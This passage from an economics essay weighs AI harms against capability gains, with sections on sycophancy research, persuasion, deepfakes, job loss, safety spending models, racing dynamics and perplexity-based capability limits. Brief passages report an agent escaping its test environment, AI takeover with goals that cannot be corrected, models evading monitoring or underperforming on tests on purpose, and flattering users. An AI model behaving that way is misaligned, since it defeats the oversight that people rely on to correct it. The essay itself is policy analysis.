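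With weak climate policy, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first version and a quarter in the second. With the best carbon tax, they cancel only 3.6% and 1.1%. Ye and colleagues find that climate policy also increases the best level of investment in AI. Holding warming below 2 °C raises that level in 2100 from 3.3% to 3.7% of output with modest AI, and from 5.1% to 12.7% with an industrial revolution. If emissions were inseparable from AI, a limit on emissions would limit AI too. However, DICE assumes that a substitute can remove every tonne at some price, so the result partly follows from that assumption.

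Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water. Operators can instead circulate the same water in a closed loop or cool with air, which usually takes more electricity. Evaporating water strains local supplies, so building in a wet region also helps. These remedies cost money but leave the computing unchanged.

### Private data, bias and invented facts

A model may memorise a phone number from its training text and repeat it to a stranger. Developers can delete personal details and repeated passages, which models memorise most readily. A stronger protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the finished model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's records, and *M* the training method. For every set of possible results, *S*,

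P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

If ε is 0.1, adding someone's records can raise the chance of any result by at most about 10.5%. Developers achieve this bound by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on subjects that few records mention.

Some loss of privacy doesn't come from memorised text. An assistant has to read someone's email to answer it, but it doesn't have to pass the email to anyone else. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) points out that AI could erode privacy without any accident or obvious misuse, by making data easier to collect and sell. The ability to piece together scattered facts about a person is useful to both biographers and stalkers, so that part of the harm looks entangled with the capability.

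Bias often comes from training data that covers some groups badly or records unfair decisions. Better data then improves the product as well as reducing the harm. But some unequal treatment remains even with perfect records, for a mathematical reason that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017. Suppose a bank uses AI to flag applicants who are likely to default on a loan. Let *p* be the share of a group who would default, *v* the share of flagged applicants who would default, and *m* the share of defaulters the system misses. The share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags is then

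p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of the borrowers a bank's system flags would default, and the system misses 20% of those who would default. It then seems equally good for both groups. But if half of the first group and a fifth of the second would default, it wrongly flags 20% of reliable borrowers in the first group and 5% in the second. The bank can equalise these rates only by letting the 80% or the 20% figure differ between the groups. A more accurate system would narrow the gap, and one that never flagged a reliable borrower would close it.

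Greater capability also helps with fabricated statements. Bengio and colleagues report that these have become less common, though even leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A developer can have the model look up sources or decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose a test awards one mark for a right answer, none for declining and minus *k* for a wrong one. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above

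k/(1 + k).

If wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing scores better on average than not answering, so training on those scores teaches a model to guess. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Customers then miss some guesses that would have been right. A doctor would gladly accept that loss, but someone trying to remember the name of a film might prefer the guess.

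### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for it at each stage of training in five families of models. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every model with later training did drop answers for that reason. This suggests that developers teach the habit by accident. It doesn't prove that they can remove it without making models worse at conversation, because the same later training also makes a model good at conversation.

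Some experiments find that models can be trained to be less sycophantic without losing accuracy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had Google models answer questions normally, then trained them to give the same answers when the user had suggested a wrong one. The models became less sycophantic and did no worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But a model could keep its score and still become too stubborn to accept a user's correct suggestion, which MMLU doesn't test.

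Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, directly tested whether training models to resist pressure makes them stubborn. They measured how often four small open models abandoned a right answer when a user merely insisted on a wrong one, and how often the models corrected a wrong answer when shown evidence. The training reduced caving to pressure in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became less responsive to evidence on at least one measure. On a fact-checking task, one model's rate of caving fell by 33 percentage points, while its rate of accepting good evidence fell by about 50 points.

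That trade-off came largely from the training method. When the researchers trained the same model on examples of both pressure and evidence, caving on the fact-checking task still fell by 26 points, and the model accepted good evidence slightly more often. The combined training was less successful elsewhere, failing to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 combinations. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used separate rewards for resisting pressure and heeding evidence, and reduced sycophancy in all five models they tried.

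Warmth may be harder to preserve. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven more often failed to give users validation they deserved. For example, someone who made a good decision after a bereavement may want to hear that, and saying so is accurate as well as kind. Even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth caused the problem in two of four models. Instructions are crude, though, and better training might do for warmth what it did for evidence.

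Deferring to users can also raise a model's average accuracy without helping anyone. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a student's wrong suggestion lowered one small model's accuracy by 15%, while a right suggestion raised it by 14.7%. If students are right slightly more than half the time, the model scores better by deferring. But the gain comes from students who already had the right answer, and the students who were wrong get worse advice.

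### Persuasion and deepfakes

An AI model's ability to explain things can be used to teach people something true or persuade them of something false. The experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) gave models nearly identical instructions, which differed only in whether to argue for a conspiracy theory or against it. Arguing people out of such beliefs is a benefit. Bengio and colleagues describe one experiment in which conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still present two months later.

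Dishonesty may be easier to remove than persuasive skill. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One kind of further training raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness about the same. A developer can therefore make a model more truthful without making it a worse teacher. A propagandist would be somewhat less persuasive but could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to present.

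People can't be relied on to resist false arguments. Across the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. The rates were 82% and 60% at people's first encounter with the model, but 81% and 78% on the final trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

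Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Bengio and colleagues report that 2.2% of more than 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries said someone had made fake intimate images of them. Developers can make such images harder to produce by filtering sexual images out of the training data, without removing anything most customers use. The harmful uses of voice cloning are harder to separate from the legitimate ones, because a film studio dubbing an actor and a fraudster imitating someone's daughter both want the voice to sound real. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. A voice-cloning company can ask for proof of the speaker's consent, and a bank can call the customer back before moving money. Cameras and recorders can also add a digital signature to genuine recordings, though this may reveal who made them.

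### Job loss

When AI replaces a worker, the labour saved is the benefit. Suppose a company pays a translator $600 for a job that AI can do equally well for $20. Switching to AI saves the company $580. If the translator earns $400 from other work in the same time, the translator loses $200, and the net gain to the two of them is $380. Keeping the translator on would prevent this loss but also give up the saving.

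Economists call a loss that reaches people through prices or wages a pecuniary externality. Smoke destroys something, but the company keeps most of the fee that the translator loses, so the remedy is redistribution. If the government takes $250 from the company and gives it to the translator, the company is still $330 better off and the translator is $50 better off.

In practice, governments struggle to identify everyone who has lost out, and the taxes have their own costs. The company and the translator may also live in different countries. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could raise growth in rich countries more than twice as much as in poor ones. Money also doesn't replace the standing and sense of purpose some people get from work.

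National studies in Denmark and the United States have so far found no effect of AI on overall employment, but several other studies found falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to it. On one freelance platform, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Slower adoption would give people more time to retrain or find other work, so some of the hardship of a sudden change is separable from AI's core capability. However, slower adoption would also delay the savings from AI, and studies of retraining programmes have found mixed results.

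### Concentration of power

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that AI could produce monopolies if it gives large companies an increasing advantage. One reason is the high fixed cost of training. If a model costs $500 million to train, the cost per customer is $50 with 10 million customers and 50 cents with a billion. The largest company can therefore charge less than its rivals, which benefits customers until the rivals go out of business and the company can raise its prices.

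Automation can concentrate political power in a similar way. Governments have always needed many people to carry out orders, and those people could refuse. A ruler who can replace clerks and soldiers with AI saves their wages and no longer needs their consent. Courts and elected legislatures can limit what a ruler does with the technology, much as competition law can restrain a company, but neither limit is guaranteed.

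Remedies for other AI harms can worsen the concentration of power. Vetting keeps the most capable hacking models away from criminals by restricting access to a few companies and the customers they approve. Releasing a model's weights spreads power more widely but gives criminals the same access as everyone else.

### Separation outside the model

Many of these remedies leave the model unchanged. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control. They argue that both the benefits and the risks come mainly from how people deploy AI, so institutions can limit the harm without making models less capable. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, new rules included circuit breakers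 that pause trading but leave the trading programs as fast as before.

The same approach works for AI agents. Bengio and colleagues note that the danger of losing control depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a company can let an agent draft payments but have a person approve them. This takes the person's time, as do the tools discussed in the previous section.

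Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, over decades, which would leave time to learn. Hospitals, for example, have reason to be cautious, because one widely sold system for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases in real use after doing well in the developer's own tests. Scores on the Remote Labor Index show that AI agents have become more capable very quickly since the essay appeared, but they don't measure how quickly AI is being adopted, which is what the prediction is about.

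The argument is weaker when anyone can get a capable system. A bank can restrict its own agent but not a thief's. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because they must answer to patients and regulators, a constraint criminals don't face. Even a careful organisation may be under pressure to drop its precautions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how Uber's engineers switched off a self-driving car's emergency brake, partly because they feared that too much braking would make it look worse than its competitors. The car then killed a pedestrian in 2018.

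Narayanan and Kapoor propose to address catastrophic risks through resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks and failures. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software owners can fix flaws. These defences work regardless of who runs the model, and they don't make it less useful. But they take time and money, and the people who pay for them are often not the ones who profit from AI. The slow repair of open-source software after Project Glasswing shows that defences can lag far behind a new capability.

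### How the judgements can change

A new method can turn an apparently entangled harm into a by-product, as happened when Ma and colleagues added examples of good evidence to their training. As models improve, harms that come from their failures, such as fabrication, tend to shrink, while harms that come from their successes tend to grow. Deepfakes were once easier to detect because poor quality made some of them look or sound wrong. Now that they are better, viewers in one study recognised only 10.7% of AI-generated videos without warning labels and 21.6% with them. In another study, each tenfold increase in training computation made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive.

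AI's effect on jobs depends on which tasks it can do. Bengio and colleagues report that automating the easier parts of a job tends to raise wages and reduce the number of workers, while automating the expert parts lets more people do the job for less pay. A translator may earn more when software handles only routine passages, but may lose the job if the software can later handle the difficult ones too.

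## Abatement costs and safety spending when danger rises with capability

Many AI harms are partly entangled with capability, so safety work can remove some of the danger, but reducing the rest requires using less capability. The cost of removing carbon dioxide rises steadily towards the price of a substitute, whereas the cost of removing a partly entangled hazard can jump once safety work has removed all it can.

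### A worked example

Let *k* be the share of available AI capability that people use, from 0 to 1, and suppose it brings a benefit of 100*k*. Developers can add technical safeguards of strength *a*, also from 0 to 1, at a cost of 5*k* × *a*^2.6. The exponent is the one in DICE, so the cost rises steeply as the safeguards approach full strength. The hazard is

k × [(1 − φ)(1 − a) + φ].

With full use and no safeguards, the hazard is 1. Safeguards can remove only the separable part, 1 − φ. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

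If φ is 0, full safeguards remove the whole hazard at a cost of 5, a twentieth of the benefit. If φ is 0.3, the same safeguards remove only 70% of it. To remove 85%, people also have to halve their use of AI. They lose 50 in benefits and spend 2.5 on safeguards, for a total of 52.5. Removing the whole hazard means giving up AI altogether, at a cost of 100.

| Hazard removed | Cost if φ = 0 | Cost if φ = 0.1 | Cost if φ = 0.3 |
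|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 85% | 3.3 | 4.3 | 52.5 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 5.0 | 68.3 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With φ at 0.3, the marginal cost just before the 70% point is 13 ÷ 0.7, or about 19 per unit of hazard. Beyond that point, giving up a unit of capability loses 100 in benefits, saves 5 on safeguards and removes only 0.3 units of hazard. The marginal cost is therefore 95 ÷ 0.3, or about 317 per unit of hazard, 17 times as high. The first half of the hazard is cheap to remove in all three columns, so low early costs are weak evidence that removing the rest will also be cheap.

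The best policy also depends on how much damage each unit of hazard does. With φ at 0.3 and damage per unit between 19 and 317, the best choice is to install full safeguards and keep using AI. Above 317, the remaining hazard does more damage than AI is worth, so it is better to stop. If φ is 0, no amount of damage per unit would justify stopping, because safeguards can remove the whole hazard at a cost of 5. The entangled share therefore matters most for catastrophic dangers.

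### The value of research that lowers φ

Suppose a government wants to remove 90% of the hazard. This costs about 68 when φ is 0.3 and 5 when φ is 0.1, so research that lowers φ from 0.3 to 0.1 is worth about 63. Research that halved the price of safeguards but left φ at 0.3 would save only 0.8, because nearly all of the cost is lost benefit. Even a one-in-ten chance of lowering φ to 0.1 would be worth more than that.

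The removable virology modules described earlier are an attempt at this kind of research. If a danger comes from the same skill as the benefit, such research will fail, and the government will still face a cost of 68.

The example assumes that every unit of capability is equally valuable and equally dangerous. In practice, people could give up the least valuable uses first, and vetting could restrict the most dangerous ones, so the jump at 70% would be more like a steep slope. The example is too optimistic in other ways, because the hazard may grow faster than capability, and a country that cuts its own use may gain little if others don't. It also treats φ as known and leaves out timing and outside defences such as repairing software.

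### How much to spend on safety

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts with the value that American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also points out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

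In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period, usually ten years, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. With *s* as the share of GDP spent on safety, the risk is

δ₀ × [φ + (1 − φ) × e^(−αs)].

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending cannot remove, and α measures how well spending works. (Jones uses φ for the share that spending can remove.) In the central case, δ₀ is 1% and half of that risk is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

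In that case, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. By the formula, this lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. This small reduction is worth the money because, in the model, a person's remaining life is worth more than 100 times a year's consumption. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't give the probability that a real safety budget would be worthwhile. All of these results ignore future generations, and giving those generations a modest weight raises the average to 18.4%.

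Whether to spend anything depends on whether the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this as

effectiveness × period in years × value of the removable risk.

In the central case, the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the first dollar buys 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or about $3, worth of safety. If only 10% of the risk is removable instead of 50%, the first dollar buys 60 cents' worth, and the best budget is zero. The same is true if spending is one-fifth as effective. The best budget falls to zero abruptly, since it is still above 5% of GDP when 20% of the risk is removable.

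Jones takes AI development as given, so spending on safety never reduces AI's capability or the income it brings. The model calculates how much to spend on reducing only the part of the risk that can be separated from AI's capability. Because it doesn't include the option of building less capable AI, a best budget of zero may mean that almost all of the risk is inseparable from its capability, rather than that the risk is acceptable.

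### Growth against extinction

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), considered whether to have the technology at all. Jones later summarised its question as what one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept if AI raised growth to 10% a year. Safety spending is not an option here, so people have to take the growth and the risk together or refuse both, which in effect sets φ to 1.

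The answer depends on how much rich people value becoming richer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, measure the value of consumption, *C*, as

(C^(1 − θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ),

where a higher θ means that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*, which grows without limit. When θ is 2, it becomes 1 − 1/*C*, which never exceeds 1, however rich people get.

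Suppose people now consume 20 times what they need to survive, discount the future by 2% a year, and would see their consumption grow by 1.75% a year without AI and by 10% with it. If θ is 1, they should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to about 52%. If θ is 2, the limit is just under 2%. Whether they should accept a risk between those limits therefore depends on θ, which economists find hard to measure.

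The acceptable risk also rises if AI lengthens lives. Suppose half of the 2% discount rate reflects the yearly chance of dying, and AI halves that chance. With θ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from just under 2% to about 27%, because people value extra years even when they have little use for extra income. Jones also found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

Growiec and Prettner study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect economic growth to approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30% a year, only if AI also takes over the important decisions. Otherwise, slow human decisions limit growth. In their account, the extra growth and the danger of takeover both come from giving AI control, so withholding control to avoid the danger would also give up the largest part of the benefit.

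They split the risk into stages. AI of this kind has to arrive (probability *p*₁) and take over (*p*₂). It then either has the wrong goals from the start (*p*₃) or starts with good goals and later can't be corrected (*p*₄). The probability of catastrophe is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is 50%, the result is about 19%. Safety research could lower *p*₃ and *p*₄ while keeping the fast growth. Keeping people in charge would lower *p*₂, but in this model it would also give up the fastest growth.

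Growiec and Prettner then ask what a planner acting for everyone would choose. They prefer values of θ above 1, which fit most estimates of how people treat risk. At those values, the planner would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk of extinction, and might do without the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. If θ is 1 or below, the gains from growth can outweigh the risk, though the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it.

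The amount a planner would pay to remove a risk can exceed the amount worth spending, because the spending may not work. Growiec and Prettner ask what it would be worth to eliminate the danger and keep the growth, but they don't show that any amount of spending could do this. They conclude that the world spends too little on AI safety, which follows only if extra spending would reduce the risk. Jones models the effect of spending on risk but has to guess how large it is.

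Growiec and Prettner also discuss a formula from earlier work in which the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption, *C*, and falls with society's stock of safety goods, *H*:

yearly risk = constant × C^ε × H^(−β).

If ε is 1 and β is 0.5, safety goods have to quadruple each time consumption doubles to keep the risk constant. That gets expensive, but a large enough stock of safety goods can always offset the growth in consumption. The formula therefore assumes that people can reduce the danger as much as they like by adding safety goods, without consuming less.

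All these models assume that a misaligned and very powerful AI would be disastrous. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues instead that such an AI might still trade with people who could punish theft or move to a rival AI's territory. Even an AI with no rivals might take only part of what people produce, because ruining them would leave less to take later. If Thompson is right, competition and the value of future trade could reduce the damage even where nobody can correct the AI's goals. People would still be much worse off than with an aligned AI, and the argument depends on the AI needing what people produce.

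### Safety that companies will pay for

A company has good reason to fund safety work that improves its product. Suppose its coding agent sometimes deletes customers' files, and fixing this costs $10 million but keeps $30 million of business. The company will pay for the fix even if no law requires it. Teaching models to follow instructions was also profitable because it improved the product.

Now suppose that a safeguard against biological misuse also costs $10 million and loses another $5 million in sales because it blocks some harmless questions. If it prevents an expected $200 million of harm to people who aren't customers, society gains $185 million, but the company loses $15 million. Companies sometimes accept such losses out of conviction or concern for their reputation. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive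 cost", after an agent escaped its test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But a company that repeatedly accepts such losses may fall behind competitors that don't.

Developers can also use improvements in safety to build more capable systems. In the worked example, full safeguards leave a hazard of 0.3 when φ is 0.3. If research lowers φ to 0.1 and the developer considers a hazard of 0.3 acceptable, it can triple the capability, which gives customers three times the benefit but returns everyone to the original hazard.

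This wouldn't matter if φ were 0. People with cheap solar power can use three times as much electricity without emitting more carbon dioxide from generating it. With an entangled risk, people have to decide how much of the improvement to take as lower danger and how much as greater capability. A company left to itself will probably choose greater capability, because it can sell that.

### Racing when everyone shares the catastrophe

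One might expect developers to slow down if a catastrophe would kill them too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how a race can remove this restraint. Two players, which could be companies or countries, are each able to deploy a powerful AI. Let *V* be the prize if the AI is safe, π the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the damage a catastrophe does to each player. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

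leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels when a player compares the two roles. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I* ÷ π, however large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 500. The leader expects 80 − 100 − 10, a loss of 30, and the follower expects a loss of 100, so each player would rather lead, even at a loss. Doubling the damage to 1,000 increases both losses by 100 and leaves the choice unchanged. With damage at 500, a player with no rival would gain from deploying only if the prize were above 137.5, and the two players together would gain only if it were above 262.5. In the race, they deploy if the prize is above 12.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 137.5 the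 "suicide region".

The race gets worse when a player believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Leading then reduces the expected damage by 0.1 × 500, or 50, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. A larger catastrophe would give this player a stronger reason to race.

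The result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy at once. If both held back, each would get zero, which is better than a loss of 30. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race begins. In that model, restraint can be stable if the damage exceeds the advantage of going first. An early agreement may therefore work where a late one would not, provided each side can check that the other is keeping it.

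In Tan's model, safety comes from research time. After τ years of research, the chance that the AI is safe is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.2, reaching 80% takes about eight years, and if λ is 0.4, it takes four. In a race, the main cost of safety may thus be the risk of losing while the research continues, even if the research itself is cheap. Methods that work quickly, or that developers can apply without delaying a release, are worth more in a race than slower ones that are equally effective.

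### Taxes, standards, liability and subsidies

A carbon tax works well because it charges for the harm and lets each company find the cheapest way to reduce it. A tax on AI hazard would do the same for the separable part of the hazard. In the worked example with φ at 0.3, any tax between 19 and 317 per unit leads the developer to install full safeguards, keep selling AI, and pay tax on the remaining 0.3. Above 317, the developer shuts down. A government that doesn't know φ could therefore raise the tax for years without reducing the hazard further, then suddenly lose the whole industry.

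The greater difficulty is that nobody can measure the hazard well enough to tax it. Jones asks whether governments should instead tax the advanced chips that AI runs on and spend the money on safety research. Chips are much easier to count, but a chip tax is like a tax on electricity rather than on smoke, because a careful developer pays as much as a careless one with the same number of chips. The tax gives neither a reason to add safeguards, so its effect on safety would depend mainly on what the research achieved.

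A standard requires particular precautions, such as outside testing before release. Regulators can enforce a standard without putting a price on the danger. Standards suit hazards with a known and affordable remedy. Setting a standard slightly too high can be costly when φ is large. In the worked example, requiring 75% removal instead of 70% raises the cost from 5 to about 21. A fixed standard also gives developers little reason to look for a better method than the required one.

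Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, so nobody has to estimate the hazard beforehand. It works best when a court can trace the harm and the developer can afford to pay. It could not be enforced after an extinction, and it gives a developer too little incentive to prevent damage that exceeds its assets. If an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion. But a company with $100 billion in assets can lose at most that much, so its expected bill is $1 billion. It has reason to spend only up to $1 billion on prevention, even if spending $5 billion would be worthwhile.

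Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they release a system without independent safety certification. Only the leader bears this liability, so it affects the choice between leading and following. The liability has to equal 2*D* to make the race as cautious as the two players would jointly want, because both suffer the damage. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit that much for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still help, but only if someone can test whether a system is safe enough to certify.

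Sharing the prize also slows the race. With the numbers used above, the follower would have to receive about 48% of it for the players to wait as long as they should. Inspecting each other's progress also helps while both players are far from deployment. Near deployment, inspection can make them rush, because a player who learns that its rival is about to win may release an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspection with prize-sharing.

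Research subsidies are justified for a different reason, which is that rivals can copy a safety method once a developer publishes it. The developer gets only part of the value, so it will do too little of this research. A government can pay for more without measuring how dangerous each product is. But a subsidy doesn't make developers adopt a safeguard that loses them customers. Such a safeguard, like carbon capture, needs a lasting tax or rule, whereas one that also improves the product can spread without either.

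All of these policies can reduce the separable part of the hazard. To reduce the entangled part, governments have to limit capability or its use, so they need a way to tell when a developer has reached the limit.

### A meter for capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested such a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next,

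perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, the error that developers try to reduce in the first stage of training. Pachocki argues that other training methods mostly make use of the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text.

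On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and that developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Unlike a fixed cap, this would give developers a reason to fund research that makes models easier to monitor. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

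Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that pretraining loss leaves out what models later learn through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability.

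A limit on loss could block a less capable model before a more capable one. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. A tightening limit would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason step by step appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

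Kaplan also objects that developers could respond to a cap on pretraining by changing their training, at almost no cost, to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. If so, a cap might push developers towards a kind of capability that is more dangerous for the same benefit.

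Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. Suppose a model's log probabilities for a passage add up to −300. If its software splits the passage into 100 tokens, the average is −3 and the perplexity is about 20. With 150 tokens, the average is −2 and the perplexity is about 7. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the score would still depend on which text the company used. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

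Perplexity still has advantages over counting chips. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, and perplexity captures many of these gains, which a chip count misses. Developers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, supports publishing the scores despite their faults, but notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

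Carbon emissions are easier to measure than a model's danger because chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a fuel releases when it burns, and a tonne from a power station warms the climate as much as a tonne from a lorry. A government can therefore tax coal when a company buys it and refund the tax on any carbon dioxide the company captures and stores. A model's general ability has no fixed relation to the harm it can do. Two models with nearly the same loss can perform very differently on a particular task, as Patel (2026) notes, and that task could be writing exploits. A model's danger also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it, neither of which can be determined from measures of its training.

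Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures. The others, according to 凤凰网科技, are a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry regulators, but each is harder to measure than loss. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, or do well only with tools the testers didn't try.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes relying less on any single number. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company could notice a dangerous ability that a fixed test missed, or a training change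 meant to disguise one. The wait would give them time to do this, though a rival that ignored the rule could gain up to three months with each new model. Anyone can check whether 60 days have passed, but someone would still have to decide which models are strong enough to require the wait.
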